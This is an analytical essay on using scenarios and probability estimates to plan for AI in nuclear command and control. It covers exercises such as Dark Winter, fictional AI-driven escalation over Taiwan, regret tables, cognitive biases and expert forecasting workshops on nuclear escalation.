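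Scenario planning helps when nobody can estimate the probability of an event, or when planners treat a small probability as zero. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI and the US aviation regulator had warnings about the use of aircraft as weapons, but they did not act because they thought such a plot highly unlikely. If a war that would kill 50 million people has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, planners who treat that chance as zero ignore an average loss of 50,000 lives a year.

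Possibilistic thinking can also justify too much. Montgomery and Nelson link the excessive alarm about Iraq's weapons programmes to the "one percent doctrine", under which American officials were to treat a threat with a 1 per cent chance of being real as a certainty. Almost any threat could pass that test, so a government that applied it consistently would run out of money.

Scenario planning works best when an exercise reveals a weakness that would matter in many other situations. In the 2001 exercise Dark Winter, participants played senior American officials responding to a smallpox attack. The exercise showed that policymakers understood biological attacks poorly and had few responses to choose from. Hospitals could not take in a surge of patients, and state and federal authorities clashed over policy. Officials also needed to involve the public in the response rather than see them only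 as victims.

Dark Winter, which simulated a smallpox attack on the United States, could reveal a lack of spare hospital capacity and an unclear division of authority without an estimate of how likely the attack was. No one has attacked the country with smallpox, but fixing these gaps would help in any large epidemic. The exercise was less suited to measuring them, because the size of the bed shortage depended on how fast the designers let the disease spread. An exercise on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) can be useful in the same way. If no participant knows who may overrule a software warning, the government can settle the matter before the next false alarm, whether that comes from an AI system or a broken radar.

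Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, thinks planners must also prepare for events they failed to imagine. In a passage Montgomery and Nelson quote, he warns that even excellent scenarios do "not obviate the need for strategies for coping with uncertainty." For NC3, such a strategy might mean buying warning software that operators can switch off without losing the rest of the system, and keeping the older equipment working. Both would help in a crisis that no scenario had included.

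### Nuclear crises on paper

Krepinevich uses scenarios to examine American nuclear forces in a three-way rivalry with Russia and China. One scenario describes the years from 2025 to the planning period of 2035–45, and six others branch off from it. Three of the six cover the same crisis in February 2041, in which India and Pakistan move towards war and Pakistan mobilises its nuclear forces. In one, India carries out a successful nuclear first strike. In another, India mobilises too, and the United States, Russia and China start putting their forces on alert.

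Working through the second continuation, Krepinevich found that a race to mobilise could turn into a "marathon", with nuclear forces on high alert for weeks or months. A planner who had considered only the first few hours might never have asked whether crews and submarines could keep that up. Krepinevich calls scenarios "diagnostic, not prescriptive", meaning that they reveal weaknesses in a plan but leave others to choose the remedy.

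The diagnosis still depends on his assumptions. In every scenario a three-way nuclear rivalry emerges and the US government's finances get much worse, so the scenarios cannot show how American forces would fare if either assumption were wrong. He also expected the limits in New START to last until the mid-2030s, whether by treaty or in practice. The treaty expired in February 2026, so the limits can now last only in practice.

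Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*, uses fiction to test a theory. The paradox, which the strategist Glenn Snyder described in the 1960s, is that two countries able to destroy each other may feel freer to fight small wars. On the dominant "red-line" reading, fear of all-out war keeps those wars small. On the rival "brinkmanship" reading, states use the danger of losing control to pressure each other, and they may sometimes actually lose control. Johnson wrote two stories about a war over Taiwan to see whether the red-line reading would still hold once both sides used AI.

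One scenario, set in 2030, escalates from a collision at sea to a proposed nuclear response in 85 minutes. At 06:30 a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel. By 07:20 an American advisory system has classified China's military movements as a serious threat and recommended a show of force, and five minutes later the White House approves a bomber flight. At 07:45 China's advisory system recommends a conventional attack on American bases, which Chinese leaders approve by 07:50. At 07:55 the American system proposes a limited nuclear response, and millions die in the exchange that follows.

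In the other story, Chinese drones that have lost contact with their commanders disable an American aircraft carrier. The United States responds with a conventional strike on a naval base that houses China's nuclear-armed submarines. China takes this as an attack on its deterrent and detonates a nuclear weapon high above the sea near Hawaii.

Planners can use these stories by asking what could have stopped the escalation. In the 85-minute war, people approve every major step, so a promise to keep a human "in the loop" would not have prevented it, though a rule that leaders must wait for a second source or call the other side first might have. The stories are less useful as a test of the theory. Johnson says he wants to test the red-line reading without proving anything, and he admits that such fiction relies on unfalsifiable hypotheses, yet he concludes that the stories support the brinkmanship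 reading. They can show how a small war might become nuclear, which would refute a claim that this is impossible. But under the red-line reading, as Johnson describes it, the risk is negligible, and two stories cannot show how large a risk is.

### Choosing a policy without probabilities

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models drafted under the researchers' direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider when AI might do most economically valuable work as well as people. Because experts disagree so widely about the date, the researchers advise governments to prepare for a range of futures. They compare this to the way defence ministries plan for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

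They separate investments that would be worthwhile in any of these futures from policies that make sense only if AI arrives early or late. Expertise in evaluating AI systems belongs to the first group. This includes nuclear command, where a government needs people who can test warning software even if it decides not to buy any. But some choices exclude each other, so planners need a way to compare them.

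One way is to calculate regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given world than the best available policy would have done there. Planners then choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose a government is considering three policies for AI in NC3 and scores them from 0 to 10 on how well they would preserve strategic stability in each of the Institute's four worlds. The scores below are invented, and the regrets are in brackets.

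| Policy | AI Stability Zone | AI Arms Race | Human-Controlled Stability | Asymmetric Instability | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adoption | 8 (0) | 3 (2) | 2 (6) | 5 (0) | 6 |
| AI for warning only, with human checks | 7 (1) | 5 (0) | 6 (2) | 5 (0) | 2 |
| No adoption | 3 (5) | 1 (4) | 8 (0) | 2 (3) | 5 |

In Human-Controlled Stability, for example, the best score is 8, so fast adoption, which scores 2, has a regret of 6. Using AI only for warning scores at least 5 in every world and is never more than 2 points below that world's best score. If the government considers 5 acceptable, this is the robust option, and choosing it doesn't require estimating how likely each world is.

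Now suppose someone describes a fifth world, in which people and machines each work well but the handovers between them fail. When the software is unsure, operators have to take over within seconds, but they see unfiltered alarms so rarely that they no longer know how. Fast adoption scores 9 because it involves few handovers, the warning-only option scores 2 because it relies on them, and no adoption scores 5. The regrets are 0, 7 and 4. Across all five worlds, the largest regrets are 6 for fast adoption, 7 for warning only and 5 for no adoption, so the choice changes to no adoption.

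The original four worlds have not changed, but the government has reversed its policy because one participant thought of another way for things to go wrong. A regret table covers only the worlds that somebody thought to include. Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist whom Scoblic quotes, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them.

The choice depends just as much on the scores. If warning only had scored 5 in the fifth world instead of 2, its largest regret would have been 4 and it would have remained the choice. The result can even depend on a policy that nobody chooses. If the government ruled out fast adoption from the start, the largest regrets across the five worlds would be 3 for warning only and 4 for no adoption, and warning only would again be the choice.

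Which policy looks best also depends on the rule for comparing scores. In the five-world table, the no-adoption policy has the smallest maximum regret, but it scores only 1 in the AI Arms Race and has the lowest total. Fast adoption has the highest total. No policy reaches 5 in every world, so there is no longer a robust option. The government would do better to look for a fourth policy, such as warning software combined with frequent drills in taking over from it, than to adopt whichever of the three ranks first under the chosen rule.

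### Knowing when to reconsider

Since the right policy depends on which scenario unfolds, planners choose in advance the signposts that would help them tell. They may then set a reassessment trigger, which is a commitment to reconsider a particular decision if they observe a given signpost. Wack's team did not know when the oil crisis would come, but it could tell managers what to watch for.

Johnson lists his assumptions before each story, and some of them would make good signposts. The 85-minute war requires both countries to have put AI that gives strategic advice into their NC3 networks. A government could watch budgets, contracts and official testimony for evidence that a nuclear-armed state has moved from software that detects launches to software that recommends a response. If no agreement restrained that change, it would be a sign of movement towards the AI Arms Race. A government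 that uses AI only for warning might commit to reviewing its policy and raising the matter with the other state within a month of confirming the change.

A signpost for the fifth world could come from a government's drills. Trainers would plant errors in the warning software's output and record how often operators caught them before the decision deadline. If operators missed more than one error in ten in two successive drills, the command would review whether its human checks were working. These numbers are only examples, but setting thresholds before the drills makes a bad result harder to dismiss.

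The drills are easier to observe than a rival's software. States hide the details of NC3, and they may exaggerate what their systems can do to impress an opponent. A government that sees no sign of automated advice abroad can't conclude that there is none.

Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers for AI in general, such as the point when AI systems automate more than half of AI research. But they warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, without a dramatic change in policy. People disagree about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody could specify in advance. In nuclear affairs an automatic response could be dangerous as well as ill-judged, so a trigger should lead to a meeting, not directly to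 a change in alert level.

### The probabilities that planners leave unstated

Choosing which scenarios to write takes a rough judgement of probability, and critics object that choosing which to prepare for does too. As Scoblic puts it, "Every policy is a prediction." The United States, for example, is building nuclear weapons to last for decades because officials expect to need them.

Scenario writers' own methods support the objection. Krepinevich says that scenarios do not attempt to predict, but he builds them from trends with "a significant probability of occurring". The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, started its scenarios on advanced AI with nine yes-or-no questions, which have 512 possible combinations of answers. Its researchers discarded the combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types. For example,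 they ruled out a US–China arms race in which AI does not greatly speed up AI research, because they thought it unrealistic. They also left out a future in which powerful models are freely available but nobody misuses them on a large scale. They said they did not consider it unlikely, only less useful to policymakers. A reader who sees only the finished set cannot tell whether a future was left out because it seemed improbable or because it seemed unimportant.

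Even Shell's success depended partly on judgements of probability, and Wack's most influential scenarios were the ones that came closest to forecasts. He used the exploration staff's 30 per cent estimates to discredit the "three miracles", and in 1973 he told managers that a disruption was certain.

Supporters of preparation can answer that a rough ranking is often enough. An official who wants to settle who may overrule a software warning needs to believe only that a false alarm is not absurdly unlikely. Whether the chance is 3 per cent or 10 per cent makes no difference, because the measure costs little and would help in many kinds of crisis. This answer works less well when a government has to choose between preparations. A government choosing between warning software and no AI at all must decide how much weight to give the world of failed handovers, and leaving that world out of the table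 gives it a weight of zero.

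## The case that scenarios distort judgement

Planners may be unable to avoid judging how likely their scenarios are, and Montgomery and Nelson think that reading scenarios often makes those judgements worse. They criticise "futurethink", their word for using fictional scenarios to predict what AI and other new technologies will do. Scenario writers usually deny that they are predicting anything, but an official who reads a gripping story about a war run by machines may still come away thinking such a war more likely.

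Montgomery and Nelson don't want governments to give up scenarios. They accept possibilistic thinking about events whose probability is very low or unknown, and they think scenarios can reveal assumptions that people did not know they held and help intelligence analysts filter an overwhelming amount of data. They also criticize ordinary risk assessment. People who have to estimate a probability without good data fall back on heuristics, mental shortcuts that replace a hard question with an easier one. Readers still use these shortcuts when a scenario leaves out probabilities, because they still treat some futures as likelier than others.

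### Why detail convinces

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. Both groups chose from the same nine categories, from less than 0.01 per cent to 50 per cent or more.

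The first group's average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 per cent. The second group's was 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high. But any future with both an invasion and a break in relations is also a future with a break in relations, so the longer description cannot be more probable. Tversky and Kahneman, who published the results in 1983, called this error the conjunction fallacy. The invasion supplied a believable cause, which made the break easier to imagine and so made it seem more likely.

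Each forecaster saw only one version, so none gave two contradictory answers, and the study can't show which group was further from the truth. Reading about the invasion may have reminded the second group of a cause that the first had overlooked, in which case 0.14 per cent was too low. A supporter of scenarios could reasonably count that as a success. It would justify a higher estimate for a break in relations from any cause, but the estimate for the invasion story would still have to be lower.

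The wording of a question also matters. *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, by Collins, describes the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many such errors disappear when people think about frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support him. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had also had one. Sixty-five per cent of the students gave the second group the higher figure. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25 per cent did. Someone reading a scenario about one war has no such group to count.

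### Eight things that have to happen

The false alarm over Taiwan had six steps, and at 70 per cent each, the chance of all six happening was about 12 per cent. At 80 per cent each, the chance is still only about 26 per cent, so a reader who expected the ending because every step was convincing would be wrong about three times in four. Each step would need a chance of more than 89 per cent for the whole story to be more likely than not.

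Johnson's 85-minute war over Taiwan has at least eight conditions:

1. The United States and China both put AI that gives strategic advice into their nuclear command networks.
2. A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel.
3. The American system classifies China's movements as a serious threat and recommends a show of force.
4. The White House approves a bomber flight within minutes.
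5. China's system recommends a conventional attack on American bases.
6. Chinese leaders approve it.
7. The American system proposes a limited nuclear response.
8. American leaders accept the proposal, and a nuclear exchange follows.

If each of the scenario's eight events has an 80 per cent chance of happening, the chance that all eight happen is about 17 per cent. That estimate is generous, because one of the events is a collision between two particular kinds of vessel, and no one would give that an 80 per cent chance.

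This calculation is easy to misuse, though, because a government has little reason to care whether the war starts with a patrol boat. A drone, a fishing vessel or a false radar track could set off much the same events. Suppose there were 50 such routes to war, independent of one another, and each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring over ten years. The chance of at least one occurring would be about 5 per cent, almost 50 times the chance of any single story. Tversky and Kahneman also argued that scenarios favour an outcome that a series of likely steps can produce over an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways. So one vivid story can make a reader worry too much about the route it describes and too little about all the others combined.

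### Four scenarios do not have a quarter each

The number of scenarios in a set can affect how likely each one seems. A reader with nothing else to go on might give each of the Institute for Security and Technology's four worlds a 25 per cent chance. But there are four only because the writers chose two questions and gave each two answers. If they had split the AI Arms Race into one version with a treaty under negotiation and another without, the same reader would have given each of the five worlds a 20 per cent chance, and so would have judged Asymmetric Instability less likely even though nothing in that scenario had changed.

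The scenarios in a grid can have very different probabilities, even when the grid covers every possibility. In an invented example, AI has a 30 per cent chance of being widespread in nuclear command by 2030. Strong international norms have a 20 per cent chance if it is and a 40 per cent chance if it is not. The chance of widespread AI with strong norms is then 6 per cent, and with weak norms 24 per cent. The chance of little AI with strong norms is 28 per cent, and with weak norms 42 per cent.

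The stories are also much narrower than the corners they occupy. Besides widespread AI and strong norms, the AI Stability Zone needs near-disasters over both Ukraine and Taiwan, a declaration that the United States and China initiate, and signatures from all but two nuclear-armed states. So most of that 6 per cent would belong to futures the Institute didn't describe.

### First numbers and familiar wars

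Anchoring is the tendency to start from an initial estimate and adjust it too little. Montgomery and Nelson think it is more likely when planners have only one scenario, but say that people who read several often settle on one anyway. Numbers from history can have the same effect. An analyst who wanted to know how AI would change the odds of nuclear war in a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 might start from President John F. Kennedy's estimate of "between one in three and even". That number is an unreliable starting point because estimates varied during the crisis itself. According to Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable*, Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president's group would probably have said better than even on one night, while at other times that week Sorensen himself would have said considerably less than a third.

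People also judge an event more likely when an example comes easily to mind, which psychologists call availability. Montgomery and Nelson expect this to keep AI planners focused on systems that already use machine learning rather than on new uses that could be more disruptive. For American nuclear planners, the example was Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. McDonnell (2017) writes in *Bolts from the Blue, Monsters Under the Bed* that the United States feared "an atomic Pearl Harbor" most in the early Cold War.

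Before 1941, the lack of an example may have made a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor seem less likely than it was. In 1940 Matthew Ridgway, later a famous general, wrote the opening of a wargame in which Japan attacked the Pacific Fleet there by surprise. According to DeWeerd (1967), in *Political-Military Scenarios*, Ridgway's fellow officers thought this too improbable to base an exercise on. The long absence of nuclear war could mislead people in the same way. McDermott (2026) warns that as first-hand memories of Hiroshima and Nagasaki fade, images of the destruction become less available as an emotional safeguard. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, cites research on flood plains, where people seem to prepare for losses no greater than those from the last flood. A nuclear command that has caught every false alarm so far might likewise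 prepare for none worse than those it has already seen.

Readers find a scenario plausible when it fits what they already believe, and may then take it as further support for that belief. In the main Soviet scenario for a war in Europe, NATO attacked first. Michaels notes that Western officials would have dismissed this as absurd, because the allies could hardly have agreed to attack. NATO stayed out of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but Soviet planners did not fundamentally reconsider the scenario, because they thought capitalist powers were aggressive by nature.

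### Fear and the most vivid story

A frightening scenario can make people focus on how bad an event would be and ignore how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this probability neglect. A committee that has just read about an AI launching missiles on its own may spend its time discussing that scenario when it needs to decide who checks a doubtful radar report.

Fear tends to make people cautious, but anger tends to lower their estimates of risk, so a story about a treacherous attack could leave readers more willing to retaliate. Readers may also feel less as the death toll rises, an effect called "psychic numbing". *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) examines whether this numbing and emotional shortcuts contribute to support for using nuclear weapons.

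Montgomery and Nelson use the paperclip apocalypse as an example of a story that distracts people from likelier dangers, such as an AI that deliberately seizes power. In the story, an AI with the goal of making paperclips exterminates humanity in a war over resources. They find it extraordinarily implausible but darkly funny. Their claim that other dangers are likelier is also a judgement of probability, and they offer no evidence for it.

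The organisations that pay for scenarios can add to the problem by asking for particular ones. In *A Contextual Approach to Scenario Construction*, DeWeerd (1973) wrote that the main deficiency of scenarios in defence research was that their users had usually named the crisis in advance. He recommended that writers describe the wider political situation first and then derive a range of crises from it.

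### The surprise attack of 1960

Montgomery and Nelson's main evidence that one scenario distorted nuclear policy on a large scale comes from a 1989 article by the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher. By their account, Kanwisher pointed out that 90 per cent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was highly unlikely.

Other sources support the pattern, if not the exact figure. DeWeerd, who worked at RAND, recalled that early American wargames often opened by saying that one superpower had attacked the other, "preferably by surprise", without giving a reason. Kennedy heard a briefing on a secret official study, since published in excerpts by the National Security Archive, that described a hypothetical Soviet surprise attack in the autumn of 1963 killing between 48 and 71 million Americans outright. In all the analyses that *The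 Effects of Nuclear War* examined, the Soviet Union struck first, though not necessarily by surprise. None covered a longer war, which that report described as more likely.

Planners had good reason to study a surprise attack, even an unlikely one. In the 1950s RAND had warned that a sensibly planned surprise attack could prevent the United States from mounting a sizeable retaliatory strike. A force that could survive such an attack could survive most others, so planners could use the scenario as a stress test, much as an engineer designs a bridge for a load it will probably never carry. One strategist quoted by Michaels called it "the only prudent scenario" for planning nuclear forces. But unlike an overbuilt bridge, which only wastes steel, nuclear forces that are ready to fire at once create a danger of their own.

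Montgomery and Nelson, citing the historian Alex Wellerstein, argue that planners who expect an attack without warning keep weapons on high alert and design the whole chain of command for speed. That leaves less time for officers to check an alarm and fewer chances to stop a mistaken or malicious order, so preparing for an unlikely attack has made accidental war more likely.

The evidence for the later steps is good. McDonnell describes bombers on airborne alert, missile crews ready to launch on warning, and a general in the air at all times for nearly 30 years in case an attack destroyed command posts on the ground. Bombers on airborne alert crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. Both crashes scattered radioactive material from hydrogen bombs, but neither caused a nuclear explosion.

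It is harder to show that scenarios started the process. McDonnell traces the fear of surprise attack partly to the unexpectedly early Soviet atomic bomb, North Korea's invasion of the South and Khrushchev's continued pressure over Berlin. Missiles then cut the possible warning of an attack from hours to minutes. A government that had never commissioned a scenario might still have put its forces on alert. Officials also dispute that alert shortens the time for a decision. *Prove It* (McDonnell 2018) reports that the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review kept some forces on daily alert, with the option of prompt launch, partly "to maximize decision time". If crews can fire within minutes, a president can use more of the warning time to think.

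Alert forces also frighten the other side. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) analysed whether a small initial chance of attack could grow because each side fears what the other fears. If Soviet leaders saw American bombers ready to take off, they had a reason to prepare their own, and those preparations would have confirmed the American planners' scenario.

The scenario may have lasted more because it was useful in policy arguments than because of bias. Michaels reports that Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defence secretary, used it to argue for a system to defend American missiles, and that others later used it to argue for a new missile, the MX, and against arms control. DeWeerd had already warned about scenarios whose purpose was to make a particular weapon look good. Teaching readers about heuristics won't get rid of a scenario that survives because it helps people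 argue for a weapon.

### A 1 per cent chance treated as certain

Montgomery and Nelson's second case is the "one percent doctrine" and the alarm over Iraq. Suppose officials face 100 separate threats, each with a 1 per cent chance of being real. On average one is real, but under the doctrine the government acts against all 100. This may make sense if acting means searching a ship, but not if it means invading a country.

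This case is weaker evidence against scenarios than the surprise attack, because the doctrine is a decision rule and contains no story. It starts from a stated probability, which officials must then ignore. The 2003 invasion of Iraq also had other causes. But the two cases have something in common. Montgomery and Nelson argue that worst-case thinking "retools" the agencies that look for threats, attuning them to one in particular. Such an agency may then read ambiguous evidence as a sign of that threat.

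### Do the remedies work?

Montgomery and Nelson recommend, among other remedies, that a scenario change as little of the present as possible, a rule they take from the study of counterfactual history. A scenario shouldn't depend on a sudden breakthrough in quantum computing, or on an adversary that adopts AI perfectly and completely. It should also allow for the years that armed forces spend buying and testing equipment.

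A rule that rejects scenarios needing kinds of machine learning that don't yet exist would catch many careless stories, but it can also rule out real changes. In November 2020, when the rule was published, a strict reader would probably have rejected a story in which one general-purpose program could soon pass law exams, write software and draft a staff paper. Ridgway's Pearl Harbor scenario needed no new technology, and his colleagues still found it too improbable. People remember that scenario because it came true, though, and officers must have been right to dismiss many others.

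DeWeerd's more permissive rule let a writer change anything as long as the scenario explained how the change had come about. But explanations add detail, and detail misled the forecasters in Istanbul. DeWeerd wrote that in a well-developed scenario the credibility of the other parts makes up for one weak element. Readers may react that way, but a story can never be more probable than its least likely part.

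Montgomery and Nelson also want commonplace scenarios alongside the exotic ones. A set about AI in nuclear command might include a software update that makes a warning system unreliable for a week while nothing else happens, or a crisis over Taiwan that both governments allow to die down. Including such cases would better reflect the historical record and correct the impression that every crisis ends in disaster. Michaels names more than a dozen wars and crises with a nuclear dimension since 1945, none of which led to nuclear use. But planners can't divide their time purely by probability, because they would then spend almost none of it on nuclear war.

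Another remedy is to have experts write the scenarios. They should at least get the technology right, but they are less likely to get the probabilities right. The people in Istanbul were professionals, and Philip Tetlock later found that working through scenarios could make political experts' estimates less coherent. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgements by some 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, which in a warning centre would mean seeing attacks that aren't happening. Two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements, so training may be worth more than seniority. However, judging a list of statements is easier than resisting a good story.

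Michaels proposes a test of political plausibility that doesn't depend on who wrote the scenario. The writer has to explain what nuclear weapons would achieve that other means would not, and what extreme circumstances ended the long record of non-use. The writer must also say who gives the order and when, and what the leaders expect the world to look like afterwards. Michaels finds that the Soviet first-strike scenario fails on all four counts. Its advocates gave the Soviet Union only vague aims, such as making the Americans leave Europe, and never explained how destroying part of the American arsenal would achieve them. A reviewer could apply the same test to Johnson's story at 07:55, when the American system proposes a nuclear response. The test is less useful for false alarms, because leaders who believe missiles are already on the way don't need a political aim to fire back.

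Having to answer such questions can make a writer less confident. Schelling, who ran wargames during the Berlin crisis of 1961, said it was "extremely difficult" to write a believable story in which the two sides reached nuclear war step by step without doing foolish things. Detail seems to have made him less confident and the forecasters in Istanbul more so, perhaps because he had to supply and defend every step, while they were judging a sentence someone else had written.

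### The scenarios nobody writes down

A planner who refuses to use scenarios still has expectations about how a war would start, perhaps drawn from the last war or from a film. Films and novels have both influenced presidents. Johns Hopkins APL, an American research laboratory, observes that arguments for missile defence and for deep cuts in nuclear forces both depend on judgements about how reliable deterrence is, and that these judgements usually rest on intuition. Montgomery and Nelson accept that thinking systematically about fictional scenarios is "inherently superior" to letting familiar ones shape people's views unnoticed.

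Scenarios can distort judgement, but they do not do so inherently. Officials' private assumptions differ, so their errors may partly cancel out, whereas a scenario that the whole ministry reads can push everyone's judgement in the same direction. But critics can examine the assumptions in a written scenario. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz did this with a version of the first-strike scenario by Paul Nitze, a veteran American official. Waltz pointed out that Soviet leaders would have had to believe that a huge, unrehearsed barrage would go almost perfectly, that the United States would not launch on warning, and that if it did retaliate, only about ten million Soviet citizens would die.

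Waltz published that list in 1990, when the Cold War was nearly over. Critics had been attacking the scenario since the 1970s, mostly on technical grounds such as how many American warheads would survive, and its defenders had replied with technical arguments. Few people on either side asked why the Soviet Union would want to start such a war.

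## The case for putting probabilities on scenarios

Waltz's list showed how much Soviet leaders would have had to believe before they risked a first strike. Such a list can discredit a scenario, but if a scenario remains plausible, officials need at least a rough probability to decide how much effort to put into guarding against it.

In the invented choice between adopting AI quickly in nuclear command (NC3) and using it only for warning, a higher score meant a more stable outcome. Using AI only for warning averaged 5.75 across the Institute for Security and Technology's four worlds, against 4.5 for fast adoption. In the fifth world, where handovers between software and operators fail, fast adoption scored 9 against 2 because it needs few handovers. If the first four worlds are equally likely, fast adoption has the higher expected score only when the chance of the fifth exceeds about 15 per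 cent. Two officials who put that chance at 1 and 10 per cent should therefore both choose warning only, despite their tenfold disagreement, but an official who puts it at 20 per cent should choose fast adoption.

In the strictest version of this view, a scenario helps with a decision only if someone has tied it to questions about future events, each with a date and a probability, so that its users can later find out whether they were wrong. Sceptics accept that this works for elections or border clashes but doubt that it works for nuclear war, because forecasters improve by comparing many predictions with what happened, and there have been too few nuclear crises to learn from. Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, did not doubt forecasting in general, but he publicly raised such doubts about nuclear war in March 2022 and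 helped to test the approach two years later.

### Twelve crises with 25 deaths each

Acton, Jamie Kwong and Anna Bartoux ran three one-day workshops in 2024 and published the results in the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025). The workshops covered North Korea (in Washington), Russia (in London) and China (at Stanford). Each brought together 12 to 14 people, including forecasters with strong records, nuclear specialists and experts on the country concerned. Thirty-six people completed the exercise, giving 39 sets of answers because one attended two workshops and another attended all three.

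Each group read four one-page scenarios set in 2029. Every crisis opens with 25 deaths, but the scenarios differ in the nationality of the dead, the side that struck first and the intention behind the violence. In the texts Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) published alongside *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, one China crisis begins when a Chinese destroyer enters the waters around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. A Japanese ship opens fire, a Chinese jet fires back, and 18 people on the destroyer and seven Japanese sailors die. In another, Xi Jinping dies suddenly. Amid signs of a struggle between the party and the army, a torpedo kills 21 sailors on a Japanese patrol vessel, and four more people die when Taiwan shoots down Chinese drones.

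Participants then considered how far each crisis might climb through six thresholds:

- 0: the opening crisis
- 1: another 100 deaths
- 2: the adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert
- 3: the adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region
- 4: the United States uses a nuclear weapon
- 5: the adversary uses a nuclear weapon against an American state

"Use" meant any detonation outside a country's own territory, including a test over an empty sea as well as a strike on a city. For each crisis, participants had to estimate five conditional probabilities, one for each step from a threshold to the next. They could also estimate up to ten more for jumps that skipped thresholds, such as an alert that leads straight to an attack on the United States. They discussed how each threshold might be crossed but did not share their estimates, to avoid anchoring on one another's.

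### How errors grow along a chain

Small disagreements about the probability of each step in a scenario can compound into a large disagreement about the probability of the outcome. Suppose an analyst gives three successive steps probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The chance that all three happen is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 2 per cent. If each true figure could be as little as half or as much as double the estimate, the chance could be anywhere from 0.25 per cent (0.25 × 0.2 × 0.05) to 16 per cent (1 × 0.8 × 0.2), a 64-fold range. With five steps, the range could reach 1,024-fold.

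Those extremes require every error to point the same way. If the errors were independent, some would cancel out. With a typical error of a factor of two at each step, the three-step chain would then typically fall between about 0.6 and 6.6 per cent, an elevenfold range. But an analyst's errors are unlikely to be independent, because a belief that leaders lose control of wars, or a trust in deterrence, will probably shift every figure in the chain in the same direction.

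In an example from Carnegie Endowment researchers, a five-step scenario ends in an attack on an American state. A participant who gives each step a 10 per cent chance would put the probability of the attack at 1 in 100,000, while one who gives each step a 1 per cent chance would put it at 1 in 10 billion.

### What the experts' numbers implied

The actual spread was larger still. For one of the China crises, estimates of the chance of reaching the last threshold, all-out nuclear war, differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis began again every second, war would come after eleven seconds on average by one participant's estimate, and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's. The researchers discount some of this spread, because people who write 1 in 10 billion and people who write something far smaller probably both mean "never". But even without the most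 extreme answers, the estimates differed by many orders of magnitude. The researchers could not determine, as they had hoped to, whether a crisis with North Korea was more dangerous than one with Russia or China.

In discussion, most participants stressed how hard it is to foresee the course of a crisis, but the probabilities they gave implied a good deal of confidence. There were 16 possible routes from the opening crisis to an attack on an American state. If all were equally likely, each would account for about 6 per cent of such wars. On average, participants gave 70 to 75 per cent to a single route. They disagreed about which route was most likely, with between five and eight different favourites for every crisis. For one North Korean crisis, a participant was 99.999 per cent sure that an all-out war would follow directly from the opening deaths, while another was certain that it would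 pass through every threshold in turn.

Participants agreed more about what would follow a first nuclear detonation. In about two-thirds of the answers, they thought the war was most likely to stop there, less likely to stop after American nuclear use, and least likely to reach an American state. Some of this optimism may come from the definition of nuclear use, which included a test or demonstration. Participants thought this was the most likely way to cross the nuclear threshold, and a president could leave it unanswered more easily than the destruction of a city. Participants' field of expertise was unrelated to how dangerous they thought the crises were.

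To turn the figures into advice, the researchers calculated how much a 1 per cent cut in each step's probability would reduce the chance of all-out war. On average, the last three steps in the chain ranked highest, partly because of arithmetic. If every route to war passes through every step, a 1 per cent cut in any step lowers the final probability by 1 per cent, so all the steps rank equally. If some routes skip the early steps, cutting those steps lowers the final probability by less, so the later steps rank higher. The ranking also doesn't account for how hard each cut would be. When the researchers asked participants for a practical way to make their own top-ranked step less likely, many struggled, and the researchers suspect that they proposed what they would have proposed anyway.

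A more usable finding is that, if an adversary did alert its nuclear forces, participants' figures implied a 40 to 45 per cent chance that fewer than 100 people had died by then. In the story of the false alarm over Taiwan, China's order to move its launchers is an early step of this kind. Governments have alerted nuclear forces in past crises, so analysts have some history to study. The researchers think risk reduction has neglected alerts.

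### Noise or disagreement?

The researchers most regret giving each workshop a different rivalry, because they cannot tell whether differences between the workshops came from the countries or the participants. Some participants did not know what a conditional probability was when they arrived, and some still struggled after practising. Making the jumps optional may have steered people towards step-by-step escalation. Nobody gave a range around an estimate. The crises also had no time limit, which suited the nuclear specialists, who expected events to move fast, but forecasters said that a one-year limit would have lowered their estimates.

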